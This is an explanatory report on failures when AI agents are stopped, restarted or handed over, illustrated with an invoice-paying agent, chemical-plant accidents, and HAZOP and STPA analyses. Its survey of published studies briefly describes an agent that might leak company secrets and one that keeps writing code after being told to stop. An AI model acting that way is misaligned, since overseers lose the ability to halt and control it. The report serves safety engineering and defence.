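# Failure modes at shutdown, restart and operator handover in AI systems

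## Why stopping, starting and handing over are analysed separately

AI systems can fail during normal operation, but also in the short periods when someone stops them, restarts them or hands control of them to someone else. For example, suppose a company uses an AI model to pay its suppliers. The model sends a payment of $4,000, and a second later an operator stops the program before it has recorded the payment. The supplier has the money, but the company's records show the invoice as unpaid.

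The model chose the right payment, the bank carried it out and the stop worked at once, so no component failed. The fault lies in the timing, and it may not appear until the restart, when the program reads its records and pays the invoice again.

A payment system of this kind is an *agent*, an AI model that takes actions through tools over many steps. The *harness* is the program around the model that carries out its tool calls and keeps its records. The payment is an *external effect*, a change the agent has made outside its own records, and stopping the harness does not reverse it. Many harnesses save a *checkpoint* from time to time, a copy of some of the agent's state that they can use to resume the agent. A checkpoint saved before the payment does not record it.

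A system is in *steady operation* when it does its normal work under one controller, with its safeguards in place. A *transition* is a change from one operating state or controller to another, such as a shutdown, a restart or a handover. In a *handover*, control or responsibility passes from one person, AI system or safety layer to another. A *safety layer* is a mechanism, such as a filter on a model's output, a monitor or a backup controller, that prevents or limits harm when another part fails.

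A *hazard* is a state of the system that can lead to harm under certain surrounding conditions. The unrecorded payment is a hazard, but the company loses money only if something then pays the invoice again. A *safe state* is one the system can stay in without causing unacceptable harm. A system can stop without reaching a safe state, as when a self-driving car halts on a railway crossing.

### What changes during a transition

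Much of the thinking about transitions comes from chemical plants, where a startup can take days and the people in charge of it may be out of practice. In *The Hazards of Transient Operations*, Clarke (2022), a risk engineer at the insurer Swiss Re, attributes this partly to better automation. Plants now run so long without interruption that an operator may work for years without handling an emergency or a startup. The written procedures are also rarely used, so errors in them can go unnoticed. Something similar may be true of a team that monitors an AI agent every day but restores it from a checkpoint only twice a year.

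The system's actual condition is also harder to know. *Startup Hazards* (2005), a one-page warning to plant workers from the industry-sponsored Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), mentions empty feed tanks, manual valves in the wrong position and equipment that is new or modified. A procedure is written for an assumed starting condition, which needs checking after a shutdown. The payment agent's harness has the same problem, because whether the money has left cannot be determined from its records.

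*Who Are All These People?* (2015), a bulletin from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, warns that some safeguards may not work fully during a transition. One reason is that engineers set them for normal running. For example, a device that blocks a process whenever the temperature is low will also block it while operators are trying to warm it up, so people bypass the device. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2005), the federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, adds that operators run many automatic systems by hand during startup, when numerous activities are going on at once. An AI system can have a similar gap simply because its monitor starts a few seconds after the agent it is supposed to watch.

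The people involved may also understand the system differently. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Safety Digest* warns that operators are more likely to have incompatible understandings of a unit during startup than at other times, and recommends that whoever receives a message confirm what they have understood. In the payment example, the bank has completed the transfer, the harness still lists the invoice as open, and the operator may well believe that the stop came in time to prevent the payment.

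### The Bayer CropScience restart

All of these conditions were present on 28 August 2008, when a vessel exploded at Bayer CropScience's pesticide plant in Institute, West Virginia. The fullest account is the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Pesticide Chemical Runaway Reaction Pressure Vessel Explosion* (2011).

The unit made methomyl, an insecticide ingredient. Its last vessel, the residue treater, broke down leftover methomyl in hot solvent, a reaction that gives off heat. At about 135 °C the methomyl decomposes as it arrives, but in a cold vessel it accumulates, and a large quantity can react at once when the contents warm up. The procedure therefore required operators to fill the vessel to about 30% with clean solvent and heat it before letting any methomyl in. Automatic interlocks kept the feed valve shut until the temperature, pressure and circulation were right.

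The staff were restarting the unit for the first time since engineers had replaced the vessel and the computer control system. They worked from an unapproved draft of the procedure that lacked operating details for the new controls. Upstream of the treater, the wrong mix of solvents kept the methomyl from crystallising, so it flowed onward in solution. Operators opened a centrifuge, found no crystals and concluded that the unit had not yet made any methomyl. Laboratory samples showed up to eight times the permitted concentration, but the staff were busy with faulty equipment and did not look at the results. The liquid entering the treater contained as much as 40% methomyl, compared with the usual 22%.

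Nobody had filled or heated the treater. Operators bypassed the temperature interlock, as some of them routinely did at startup because the heater could not quite bring the solvent to the required temperature. Programmers had also left the circulation interlock bypassed. At about 4 a.m. an operator opened the feed valve by hand. The night shift did not mention this at the 6 a.m. shift change, and the day-shift worker responsible for sampling the vessel did not know it was in use.

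The treater filled slowly all day. Its temperature began to climb steadily at 6:38 p.m., and a high-pressure alarm sounded at about 10:25 p.m. The control-room operator suspected a blocked vent and sent two colleagues to look. The treater exploded at 10:33 p.m. One of the two men died at the scene, and the other died 41 days later. The county's emergency director advised about 40,000 residents to stay indoors.

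Bayer had analysed the hazards of this unit beforehand. In 2005 a company team considered a runaway reaction in the treater and decided that no further protection was needed, because the temperature interlock and the written procedure would keep methomyl out of a cold vessel. The team assumed that the automatic safeguards stayed active in all operating modes. A 1994 team had also relied on the interlocks and had not considered startup or shutdown scenarios that could leave a large quantity of cold methomyl in the vessel. Both judgements were defensible for steady operation but wrong for the hours when operators had a practical reason to switch the interlock off.

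This restart was harder than most. The vessel and controls were new, and many staff had been working 60 to 70 hours a week beforehand, though investigators could not determine whether fatigue contributed. The case shows how the conditions combine. The statistics on how often they do so are weaker than their frequent repetition suggests.

### How much more dangerous are transitions?

According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's digest from around 2018, incidents occur five times more often during startup than during normal operation, and half of refining incidents occur during startups, shutdowns and other infrequent events. These are the two figures people usually cite.

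The Board took the five-fold figure from a 1995 handbook by the Center for Chemical Process Safety. The handbook's source was the 1992 edition of the insurance broker Marsh & McLennan's catalogue of large property losses, so the underlying accidents are all more than thirty years old. In *Analysis Shows Process Industry Accident Losses Rising*, Krembs and Connolly (1990) used earlier data from the same series to analyse the 150 costliest losses in the thirty years to January 1989. They found that 36 (24%) happened outside normal operation, which included startup, shutdown, maintenance on running plant and major overhauls. They thought this noteworthy because a unit may run for three years between overhauls lasting a few weeks. But they give no five-fold figure, and they ranked accidents by property damage, so an accident that killed people but destroyed little equipment could be left out.

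The Board also does not specify whether "five times more often" compares incidents per hour of operation or raw numbers of incidents, and the two could give very different figures. AIChE's *Be Smart* (2020), a leaflet about reopening plants after the pandemic, still repeats the claim, giving no source except a note that it is based on US data.

The "2010 study" behind the other figure is *Tame Your Transient Operations*, an article in the trade magazine Chemical Processing in which two ExxonMobil engineers describe a method for reviewing procedures. They write that a typical refinery or petrochemical plant spends less than 10% of its time in transient operations but has at least half of its incidents then. They did not count the incidents themselves, and cite articles that the consultant I. M. Duguid published in 1998. Their category of transient operations is very broad, including running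 with a major pump out of service, a reaction already out of control, and even a leak of hazardous material, which is itself an accident. It is therefore bound to include a large share of accidents.

Duguid went on adding to his data. Duguid (2008), in *Analysis of Past Incidents in the Process Industries*, reports on 1,000 major incidents from 1940 to 2005, in chemical plants as well as refineries. The plant was not in normal operation in 45% of them. The share varied between 37% and 50% from one period to another, with no clear trend. (In his advice on training operators, Duguid turns this into "over half".)

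More recent insurance data show a similar pattern. Clarke cites a 2016 analysis of major losses in onshore oil, gas and petrochemicals, in which operational failures were the main cause of 57% of losses. Of those, 63% occurred during transitions, and startup was by far the most common trigger. Operational failures during transitions were therefore the main cause of about 36% of all the losses, not counting any equipment failures that also occurred during transitions. The lowest count comes from the 38 significant incidents that the U.S. Chemical Safety Board investigated between 1998 and 2005, three of which occurred during the startup of continuous equipment. Those three killed 22 people, and the count excludes startups of batch processes, where operators make one load at a time.

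Better figures may not exist. In Chemical Processing's *What Is the Best Way to Manage Transient Operations* (2024), Trish Kerin, director of the IChemE Safety Centre, says she knows of nobody who logs general statistics on shutdowns or startups.

In the broader counts, between a quarter and a half of serious accidents happened during transitions, which probably take up a tenth of a chemical plant's time or less. This is good evidence that transitions in these plants have more than their share of accidents. It does not establish how many times riskier transitions are, because calculating that also requires a reliable figure for the time spent in each state.

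No comparable accident rate for AI systems has come to light. The closest figure comes from *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study that used two language models to classify some 1,400 reports of harm from AI. Perez found no stop in roughly 80% of the 1,213 incidents he kept. This figure does not show how many harms began with a stop, a restart or a handover, and a rate would also require a count of the transitions that went well. The chemical percentages cannot be applied to AI agents, because an agent's restart may take seconds and happen many times a day. The mechanism does carry over: a rarely used procedure, an uncertain state, a safeguard that is off, and people who disagree about what the system is doing.

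### Three ways to stop a machine

Machine builders treat the manner of stopping as a design decision. IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines (*Safety of machinery*, sixth edition, 2016), has a clause on categories of stop and separate clauses on preventing unexpected startup and on suspending safety functions. Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* explains how a maker of robot arms applies the three stop categories. Each category has a rough counterpart in software.

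| Category | What happens to the machine | Rough counterpart for an agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Power goes off at once | The operator kills the harness mid-action |
| 1 | The machine comes to a controlled stop, then power goes off | The harness finishes or undoes the current action, records it, then exits |
| 2 | The machine comes to a controlled stop and power stays on | The harness pauses and keeps its memory and connections |

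Category 0 is sometimes the dangerous choice, even though it looks cautious. A machine can keep moving after its power is cut. Schneider Electric's *Definitions*, from a manual for motor drives, warns of death or serious injury if people enter the machine's zone while it coasts down. An electromagnet holding a steel plate will drop it when the power is cut. Perez gives the everyday example of an escalator, where pressing the stop button needlessly can injure riders.

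An emergency stop may be category 0 or category 1, depending on a risk assessment of the machine, according to the motor manufacturer JVL, which quotes an older edition of the standard. Control Design's *How machines stop in emergency situations* lists what the designer has to weigh: the time the machine needs to stop, the damage from not waiting for a controlled stop, and the risk to people either way. On an assembly line, a controlled stop may mean slowing the conveyors and robot arms before the power goes off. This requires the controls to keep working for a little longer, so it is a poor choice if the controls are what failed.

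The operator in the payment example made a category 0 stop. A category 1 stop would have given the harness time to record the $4,000. But if an attacker had taken over the agent and was emptying the account, the same delay could have let another payment through, which would have been a greater loss than an incomplete record. The better stop therefore depends on the situation. The European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to halt a high-risk system "in a safe state", but Perez points out that this requirement rarely comes with enough detail to determine what a safe state is.

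How a system is stopped also determines what condition it is in when the next person restarts it. CCPS's *Guidelines for Process Safety During the Transient Operating Mode* covers startup after normal, unscheduled and emergency shutdowns separately. It also distinguishes emergency shutdowns that end in the usual idle condition from those that leave the plant in some other safe state. An operator with a single startup procedure may therefore be following instructions meant for a plant, or an agent, in a different condition.

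## Listing the operating states and finding the hazards in each transition

Analysts can miss the hazards of a transition because nobody has listed the transition. A list of operating modes and the safeguards active in each might have prompted Bayer's 2005 review team to ask whether the temperature interlock stayed on during startup.

### A table of states and transitions

Eight states are enough to describe the agent that pays invoices. It is *off* when nothing is running and no work is unfinished, and *starting* while the harness loads its records and connects to the bank. It is *steady* when it pays invoices with its normal safeguards in place, and *degraded* when it keeps working without one of its safeguards or connections. It is *paused* when it takes no action but keeps its memory and connections. It is *stopping* from the stop command until its process ends, and *stopped* once the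 process has ended, perhaps with work unfinished. It is *restoring* while the harness rebuilds the agent's state from a checkpoint and other records.

Eight states give 56 possible moves from one state to another (8 × 7). The analyst decides which of these the system should permit, then adds any that can happen without permission, such as a crash. For each move the table records the trigger, who is in control before and after, and which safeguards are active. The main rows for the invoice agent might look like this:

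| Transition | Trigger | Controller before → after | Safeguards active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off → starting | Operator starts the harness | Nobody → harness | Spending limit |
| Starting → steady | Monitor and bank connection respond | Harness → agent | Spending limit, monitor |
| Steady → degraded | Monitor fails | Agent → agent, with a clerk approving each payment | Spending limit, clerk's approval |
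| Degraded → steady | Monitor responds again and supervisor agrees | Agent and clerk → agent | Spending limit, monitor |
| Steady → paused | Supervisor gives "pause", or a payment exceeds a set amount | Agent → supervisor | Spending limit, monitor |
| Paused → steady | Supervisor gives "resume" | Supervisor → agent | Spending limit, monitor |
| Steady → stopping | Supervisor gives "stop" | Agent → harness | Spending limit, monitor |
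| Stopping → stopped | Harness records the last action, withdraws bank access and exits | Harness → supervisor | Spending limit, monitor |
| Steady → stopped | Crash or power cut | Agent → nobody | Spending limit |
| Stopped → restoring | Supervisor gives "resume" | Supervisor → harness | Spending limit, read-only bank access |
| Restoring → steady | Harness finds that its records match the bank's | Harness → agent | Spending limit, monitor |
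| Restoring → stopped | Harness finds a payment it cannot match | Harness → supervisor | Spending limit, read-only bank access |
| Stopped → off | Supervisor confirms that no work is unfinished | Supervisor → nobody | Spending limit, no bank access |

Several problems are visible before any formal analysis. After a crash, nobody is in control until someone notices it. The spending limit, which the bank enforces, is the only safeguard active in every row. The command "resume" has two meanings, because a paused agent can carry on from memory but a stopped one must be restored first. No row leads directly from stopped to steady, so the harness should make that transition impossible.

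A useful entry for each restart records which settings return to their default values. *STPD* (Harel, 2026) gives the example of a friendly-fire accident at Kandahar in 2001. After someone changed the battery in a GPS unit, the unit reset to its default navigation mode and supplied the coordinates of its own position instead of the Taliban target's.

### Reviewing a procedure step by step

The table identifies the transitions, but a restart may consist of many steps, and each can go wrong. Chemical engineers examine such steps with a *hazard and operability study*, or HAZOP. Usually, a team takes one part of a plant at a time and combines a quantity such as flow with a *guideword* such as "no", "more" or "reverse". For each combination, the team works out its possible causes and consequences, and which safeguards would help. Haugen and Rausand, in *Risk Assessment*, trace the method to work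 at the chemical company ICI in 1963, and treat the study of procedures as a separate type of HAZOP.

In a procedural study, the team reviews written instructions instead of pipes and vessels. *Performing HAZOP of Startup/Shutdown Procedures* (2013), a conference paper, describes a review in which the team considers what happens if operators miss a step, delay it or do it out of order. The review produces a list of conditions that must hold before a step can begin (engineers call these *permissives*), contingency plans, and a list of essential safeguards.

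Suppose the company has this procedure for restarting its invoice agent:

1. Confirm that the old process has ended.
2. Download the bank's list of payments.
3. Mark every invoice on that list as paid.
4. Start the monitor.
5. Start the agent.
6. Release the queue of unpaid invoices.

The team applies the guidewords to each step in turn:

- **Skipped:** If the operator omits step 3, the agent pays the $4,000 invoice again.
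- **Late:** If step 5 comes three hours after step 2, a clerk may have paid some invoices by hand in the meantime.
- **Out of order:** If step 2 comes before step 1, the old process can send one more payment after the download. If step 5 comes before step 4, the agent starts without a monitor.
- **Incomplete:** The operator may download only the first page of a long list.
- **Repeated:** If the operator performs step 5 twice, two agents work through the same queue.

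These findings suggest a permissive for step 6. The harness should release the queue only if the bank's list is complete and recent, the monitor is running and exactly one agent process exists. When a script carries out the restart, the team can study the script in the same way.

The method requires a procedure to study, but a team may change a model or its instructions while the service is running without any written steps. Such a change is the software equivalent of online maintenance, which Bridges and Clark (2011), in *How to Efficiently Perform the Hazard Evaluation (PHA) Required for Non-Routine Modes*, include among the non-routine modes, alongside startup and shutdown. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, decided against HAZOP because it assumes parts with a clear design intent, and they wanted to allow for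 adversarial behaviour. A restart script suits the method better than an agent's reasoning does, because it has definite steps and a known purpose.

### System-Theoretic Process Analysis

A procedural study starts from the steps, so it may miss that the wrong person can order a restart, or that the person ordering it has misleading information. *System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (STPA) starts instead from who controls what. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) explains the method, which is designed for accidents that can happen even when every component works as specified.

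One of their examples is the Mars Polar Lander's transition from descent to touchdown, when it had to shut down its descent engines immediately. Its engineers had chosen to start the landing software early, to spread the load on the processor. When the legs unfolded, their sensors produced false signals. The software treated these as a landing and shut down the engines while the spacecraft was still 40 metres above the surface. The engineers knew that the sensors behaved this way, but this information was not in the software requirements.

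STPA has four steps, and the invoice agent can serve as an example for all of them.

**Losses and hazards.** The analyst first lists the outcomes that the people concerned want to avoid. Here the company may pay money it does not owe, or a supplier may not receive money on time. The analyst then lists the hazards that could lead to these losses:

- H1: the agent can pay an invoice that is false or already paid.
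- H2: the company's payment records differ from the bank's.
- H3: invoices are falling due and nobody is handling them.

Reversing each hazard gives a constraint on the system. For H2, the constraint is that the company's records must agree with the bank's.

The next step is to draw the control structure, a diagram of who gives commands to whom and what information comes back. The supervisor sends "stop" and "resume" to the harness, the harness runs the agent, and the agent sends payments to the bank. The bank sends confirmations back to the harness, which displays the agent's status to the supervisor. The analyst also notes each controller's *process model*, meaning what that controller believes about the thing it controls. The supervisor's beliefs come from a status screen based on the harness's records, so they will be wrong whenever those records are wrong.

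**Unsafe control actions.** An *unsafe control action* is a command that leads to a hazard in a particular context. Leveson and Thomas give four types:

- The controller does not give the command when the system needs it.
- The controller gives the command and this leads to a hazard.
- The controller gives it too early, too late or in the wrong order.
- The command ends too soon or lasts too long.

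The context is essential because a command that was always unsafe would not be in the design. Braking, for example, is right for an aircraft during landing but dangerous during takeoff. Analysts also keep an unsafe control action on the list even when a safeguard exists, since the safeguard may fail. The bank might reject a duplicate payment, for instance, but the company should not rely on that.

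For "stop" and "resume", the list might contain these eleven entries:

| No. | Command and type | Unsafe control action | Hazard | Design requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stop, not given | Supervisor does not stop the agent while it is paying false invoices | H1 | Harness pauses the agent automatically when a supplier's bank details change |
| 2 | Stop, given | Supervisor stops the agent after it sends a payment but before it records it | H2 | Harness records each payment before sending it and again when the bank confirms it |
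| 3 | Stop, given | Supervisor stops the wrong agent while another is paying false invoices | H1, H3 | Screen displays each agent's name and current payment, and confirms which one has stopped |
| 4 | Stop, too late | Supervisor stops the agent after the bank has received a batch of false payments | H1 | Harness holds large batches for 30 minutes before sending them |
| 5 | Stop, out of order | Supervisor stops the agent before the scheduler, which then starts a new copy | H1 | A single command disables the scheduler and then stops the agent |
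| 6 | Resume, not given | Supervisor leaves the agent stopped after a false alarm | H3 | Harness passes invoices to a clerk two days before they are due |
| 7 | Resume, given | Supervisor resumes the agent while a sent payment is missing from the records | H1, H2 | Harness compares unfinished payments with the bank's list before sending anything |
| 8 | Resume, given | Supervisor resumes the agent while a known false invoice is still in the queue | H1 | Harness sets aside suspect invoices until a person releases them |
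| 9 | Resume, given | Supervisor resumes an agent that a colleague stopped for a reason still under investigation | H1 | Harness displays who stopped the agent and why, and requires that person or a deputy to agree |
| 10 | Resume, too early | Supervisor resumes the agent before its monitor is running | H1 | Harness accepts "resume" only while it is receiving a signal from the monitor |
| 11 | Resume, out of order | Supervisor resumes the agent before the clerk has returned the invoices | H1 | A shared record assigns each invoice to either the agent or the clerk, never both |

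No entry has the duration type, because Leveson and Thomas apply it only to continuous commands, and "stop" and "resume" are single events with no duration. A stop that lasts too long therefore appears as a missing "resume" (entry 6), and one that ends too soon appears as a premature "resume" (entry 10).

**Loss scenarios.** Finally, the analyst works out how each unsafe control action could come about, and how a correct command could still fail. Carlucci and colleagues use four questions from a later method by Thomas, which can be applied to entry 7:

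- *The supervisor has correct information but makes the wrong decision.* The screen displays an unmatched payment, but there is a backlog and the supervisor resumes the agent anyway.
- *The supervisor has wrong information.* The screen lists the invoice as unpaid because the harness never recorded the payment.
- *The supervisor gives the right command, but the harness does not receive it properly.* The supervisor orders a comparison with the bank's list before any payment, but a fault in the connection drops that part of the command.
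- *The harness receives the right command, but the result is not what the supervisor expected.* The harness makes the comparison, but the bank's list is an hour out of date and does not yet include the payment.

The last scenario shows that the requirement for entry 7 is incomplete, because the harness must also wait until the bank's list covers the time of the stop. The requirement for entry 6 creates another gap by giving work to a clerk who was not in the original control structure. Entry 11 exists only because of that clerk. Analysts therefore need to repeat the steps after they change the design.

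### What published analyses of AI systems cover

According to *Performing HAZOP of Startup/Shutdown Procedures*, most risk assessments of chemical plants concentrate on normal operation. Three published STPA studies list enough unsafe control actions to test whether the same is true of AI risk assessments.

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) examines an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might leak the company's secrets. It gives examples for four control actions from a longer list. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) works through an imaginary intelligence agency that uses an AI agent to find bomb threats in chat messages. Carlucci and colleagues analysed a coding agent inside a generic AI developer reconstructed from public documents.

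| Study | Unsafe control actions printed | Stopping | Resuming or resetting | Handing over, in a broad sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mylius | 15 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Barrett and colleagues | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Carlucci and colleagues | 22 | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 41 | 14 | 4 | 6 |

The handovers are requests for a human to check suspicious work, and cases where a trusted model's answer replaces the agent's. Even without them, 18 of the 41 unsafe control actions (44%) concern stopping, resuming or resetting, so these studies clearly do consider transitions. But the numbers are small, and Mylius chose his examples to illustrate the method, so the percentage might not hold in a full analysis.

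Of the 14 entries about stopping, 13 concern whether someone orders a stop, when, or for how long. In Mylius's study, for example, the team responsible for the safeguards delays a shutdown after an attempted leak. He attributes this to pressure to finish research and to security staff who lack the authority to insist. The remaining entry, from Carlucci and colleagues, concerns carrying out the stop. Their agent keeps writing code after an engineer has told it to stop.

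The return to operation receives much less attention. Only one of the 41 entries describes a wrong decision to return a stopped system to use. In that example, by Barrett and colleagues, a human controller wrongly believes that the agent is now safe and reinstates it. Mylius's three entries on resetting concern the agent's memory, which the harness is supposed to clear between tasks. The reset may fail, come too late or interrupt complex work. In one of his loss scenarios, a software bug leaves some of the memory intact, and nobody finds out because the system doesn't check that the reset succeeded.

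The loss scenarios in the study by Carlucci and colleagues describe in more detail what can go wrong during a stop. A shutdown may depend on the cooperation of the program being shut down. Programs the agent started may keep running after the agent has ended. An agent that ends while it has exclusive use of a file may leave the file locked. A stop can also corrupt the system by interrupting an operation between its destructive and constructive phases, a case similar to the unrecorded payment.

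The same study requires that if an agent causes losses by acting faster than its overseers can respond, the company must halt it, audit what it did and change the design before resuming. But "resume" is not one of the commands in the control structure, so the analysts did not examine how a person might order a restart wrongly.

Two other methods that Carlucci and colleagues used also produced findings about transitions. One was a search for gaps in the safety frameworks that AI developers publish. These frameworks mention the power to pause or restrict a model but don't specify who holds it, although they do name someone who can authorise a temporary deployment before a full audit. Companies may well have internally assigned the power to pause, so the gap may exist only in the public record.

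The other method examines how ordinary variation in people's work can combine to cause an accident. It drew attention to what happens when a company replaces one model with another. The agent's behaviour may change overnight while its monitor is still configured for the old model. The combination could be unsafe even if every component passes its own tests.

The studies' stated scopes partly explain the pattern. Mylius analysed only deployment, not the work that precedes it. Barrett and colleagues concentrated on the operating phase. Their table has codes for system updates and decommissioning, but they left the other phases, and the interactions between phases, to future work.

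*From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) adapts STPA into a guideline called PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems) and tries it on three systems: a warning system for infections in premature babies, an automatic insulin pump and image generators that artists use for storyboards. Its nine control diagrams cover data collection and model development as well as use. It sorts unsafe control actions into malfunctions, poor design or misuse, and failures of communication. None of the article's examples concerns a shutdown or restart, though the insulin pump would have been a natural case. If a pump restarts without a record of its last dose, it may give the dose twice, as the invoice agent pays twice.

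*From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (Hong, Timperley and Kästner, 2025) uses a transition as its main example. It analyses an AI application that recommends hiking trails, and the command it examines is a change to the application's underlying model or instructions. One unsafe control action is an upgrade made before anyone has analysed its effects, which could disrupt the application's connection to its source of trail information.

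The claim that AI analyses concentrate on steady operation is therefore about half right, since the published studies contain considerable analysis of leaving steady operation but very little of returning to it.

### Whether STPA already covers transitions

A defender of STPA could reply that this is the analysts' fault. Leveson and Thomas describe the four types of unsafe control action as "provably complete", and two of them concern timing and duration. A premature restart or an overlong shutdown fits these types. Barrett and colleagues, for instance, list mistakenly reinstating the agent under duration.

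This is correct, but the four types cover only the ways a given command can be unsafe. They do not guarantee that the analyst has listed every command. Carlucci and colleagues treat stopping as a single event, so their duration column is empty. That is consistent with the handbook if a separate "resume" command covers the length of the stop. Their control structure has no such command, so their analysis leaves out how long the stop lasts. For every command that takes a system out of steady operation, the analyst should also list the command that brings it back.

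A more serious objection is that a control structure drawn for one mode leaves out changes of controller. The diagram for the invoice agent in steady operation has a supervisor, a harness, an agent and a bank. But while the agent is stopped, a clerk pays urgent invoices by hand, so the arrow to the bank should start from the clerk. A single diagram could include both arrows, but it would not show when each one applies or whether both ever apply at once.

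STPA can represent a change of controller, but an analyst can complete all four steps without considering one. Its diagrams can include two controllers of the same process, or pilots who bypass the automatic brakes in an emergency. Leveson and Thomas warn that parallel controllers may make wrong assumptions about each other's actions. The context of an unsafe control action can also include a controller's state and its previous actions.

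The table of states fills this gap. The analyst can draw a control structure for each state and compare the diagrams for the states before and after each permitted transition. If an arrow has a different source in the two diagrams, the transition includes a handover. The analyst then looks for a period when two controllers can give the command, or none can. The invoice agent needs at most eight small diagrams, several of them nearly identical.

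### How complete the list can be

Harel criticises STPA more broadly, arguing that the number of possible states grows exponentially with the number of variables, so no team can analyse them all. For example, a system with ten true-or-false conditions has 1,024 possible states and just over a million possible moves between them. The invoice agent's eight states are a drastic simplification. "Degraded" alone could mean that the monitor has failed, that the bank is responding slowly, or both.

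Harel's alternative is to define a limited number of operating scenarios, each with its own rules and permitted transitions. The system checks while it runs that all its parts are in the same scenario. If it cannot determine which scenario applies, it moves to a safe mode that permits only cautious actions. Harel regards the transitions between scenarios as a critical weak point, because parts of the system may briefly be in different states. He cites the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine whose operators could change settings faster than the software and hardware could follow.

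A check during operation could catch some situations that the designers did not foresee. But people still have to choose the scenarios, and the move to safe mode is itself a transition. A cautious response can cause harm, as with the machine that drops a steel plate when the power goes off. Harel also acknowledges that his extension makes the analysis considerably more complex.

STPA requires analysts to describe the contexts in which a command would be unsafe, not to examine every state. A partial list of states can therefore still be useful, although the state explosion is a good reason not to call any list complete. Mylius cites a pilot project at Google in which two engineers, applying STPA part-time for five months, found defects whose earlier discovery would probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

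Language models have made it possible to produce long lists of hazards quickly and cheaply. Hong and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o to generate 1,159 hazards for the hiking application in a few minutes, for less than $2. Under human supervision, they merged these into 50, then designed controls for three. Carlucci and colleagues had a language model produce about 250 loss scenarios, found them too detailed to use, and had another instance group them into 35 general patterns. Both teams relied on people to review the results, and their work suggests that the bottleneck is now deciding which entries matter.

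Carlucci and colleagues chose not to rank their findings because estimating severity and likelihood would require operating data that AI developers do not publish. Without such data, a team can still use the table of transitions to make a rough ranking, starting with the transitions that leave nobody in control and those that leave only one safeguard active. For the invoice agent, the crash meets both conditions.

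## Stopping a software agent in the middle of a task

The invoice agent's table of states lists the supervisor's stop command and the harness's exit in separate rows. A good deal of software is still running between those two events, and some of it may belong to other companies. The harness carries out the model's requests using the company's credentials, the passwords and digital keys that let a program use an account. Stopping the model does not stop the harness, and the bank's systems keep running even after the harness exits.

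### Six places to halt an agent

Perez identifies six places where someone can halt a running agent. He does not claim the list is complete, and the places are not listed in the order someone should use them.

| Place | What a halt achieves | What can continue | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | It produces no new output | Instructions it has already issued | Model provider |
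| Interfaces to tools | The agent loses access to a tool | Retries, or the same task through another tool | Company using the agent |
| The harness's server | The harness stops | A new copy of the harness, started elsewhere | Company using the agent, or its cloud provider |
| The model's servers | The model stops answering requests | The harness, with tool calls already under way | Model provider |
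| Computing hardware | Processors become unavailable | Systems that already have processors, since export controls govern buying them and not running them | Chip maker or regulator |
| Power supply | The local equipment goes off, perhaps corrupting its logs | Activity on equipment elsewhere | Utility or data centre |

Stopping an agent does not undo the effects it has already had outside the system. Suppose the model has requested twelve payments and the harness has sent five of them when the supervisor acts. None of the stops below reverses those five. Blocking the model leaves the other seven in the harness's queue, and the harness can still send them. Shutting down the harness's server stops them, unless a scheduler starts a new copy that reads the same queue. Cutting the connection to the bank also stops them, provided the agent cannot pay by another route, such as a company card.

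The tool interface is usually the best place for the company using the agent to start. The company controls it, and every external effect has to pass through it if the agent has no credentials of its own. The harness also keeps running, so it can record what happened.

### What a cancel command does

Many developers build agents with a framework, a library that supplies most of the harness. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested six frameworks: LangGraph, its JavaScript version, LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework, OpenAI Agents SDK and CrewAI. The test programs contained no AI model. Each one started a tool, cancelled the run while the tool was working, and logged whether the tool's effect still occurred.

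In every framework Khan tested, at least one way of running a tool allowed its effect to occur after the framework had reported the cancellation. In the Python frameworks, this happened when the tool ran on a separate thread, which kept running after the framework stopped waiting for it. Tools that hand control back to the framework while they wait stopped properly in the three Python frameworks where Khan tested them, but kept running in the JavaScript version of LangGraph. Someone who presses "cancel" would not normally know which kind of tool is running.

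Time limits had similar problems. CrewAI reported that a tool had exceeded its limit only after the tool had finished and taken effect. The OpenAI Agents SDK avoids the problem for some tools by rejecting time limits on tools it cannot interrupt. This seems the better design, because the developer learns about the limitation while writing the program.

The documentation for Temporal, a system for running long workflows reliably, describes cancellation as cooperative, meaning that a task receives the cancellation only if it regularly reports back. Khan's tests matched the documentation. A task that reported back stopped before it had any effect, while one that did not report back completed its action.

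Tests like these show that a failure can happen but don't measure how common it is. Khan also collected thirteen public reports of failures in pausing, resuming or cancelling agents, two of which concerned cancellation. In one, part of a LangGraph workflow did not respond to the cancellation. In the other, a LlamaIndex workflow ran to completion after its user had cancelled it or it had timed out. He treats the thirteen as a minimum, since people may never notice that a cancelled action went ahead.

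His remedy is SoundGate, a separate program that every external action must pass through. Once someone cancels a run, SoundGate blocks any further action from that run. It prevented every failure he had measured in the six frameworks and added about a millisecond to each action. However, it protects only the routes that pass through it, and it cannot recall a payment request that has already reached the bank.

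### Work passed to other agents

An agent may hand part of its task to other agents or leave results where they can read them. Cancelling the first agent does not affect what the others have already received.

In *Airlock*, Zhan, Forough and colleagues (2026) measured this in a smart-home service. A planning agent gave a faulty schedule to an assistant, which used it to control a lamp. A separate agent controlled two other devices and never read the schedule. The alarm came 15 seconds after the assistant started work. Without intervention, the assistant sent an average of 13 faulty lamp commands after the alarm.

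Rejecting the planner's schedule at that point made no difference, because the assistant had already read it, and 13 faulty commands still followed. Blocking every device protected the lamp but also stopped the two devices working correctly. The researchers' own system, Airlock, records which agent has read what. It stopped only the work that depended on the faulty schedule, so the lamp received no faulty commands and the other agent carried on normally. But the assistant could no longer give any correct answers, because everything it did after reading the schedule was suspect.

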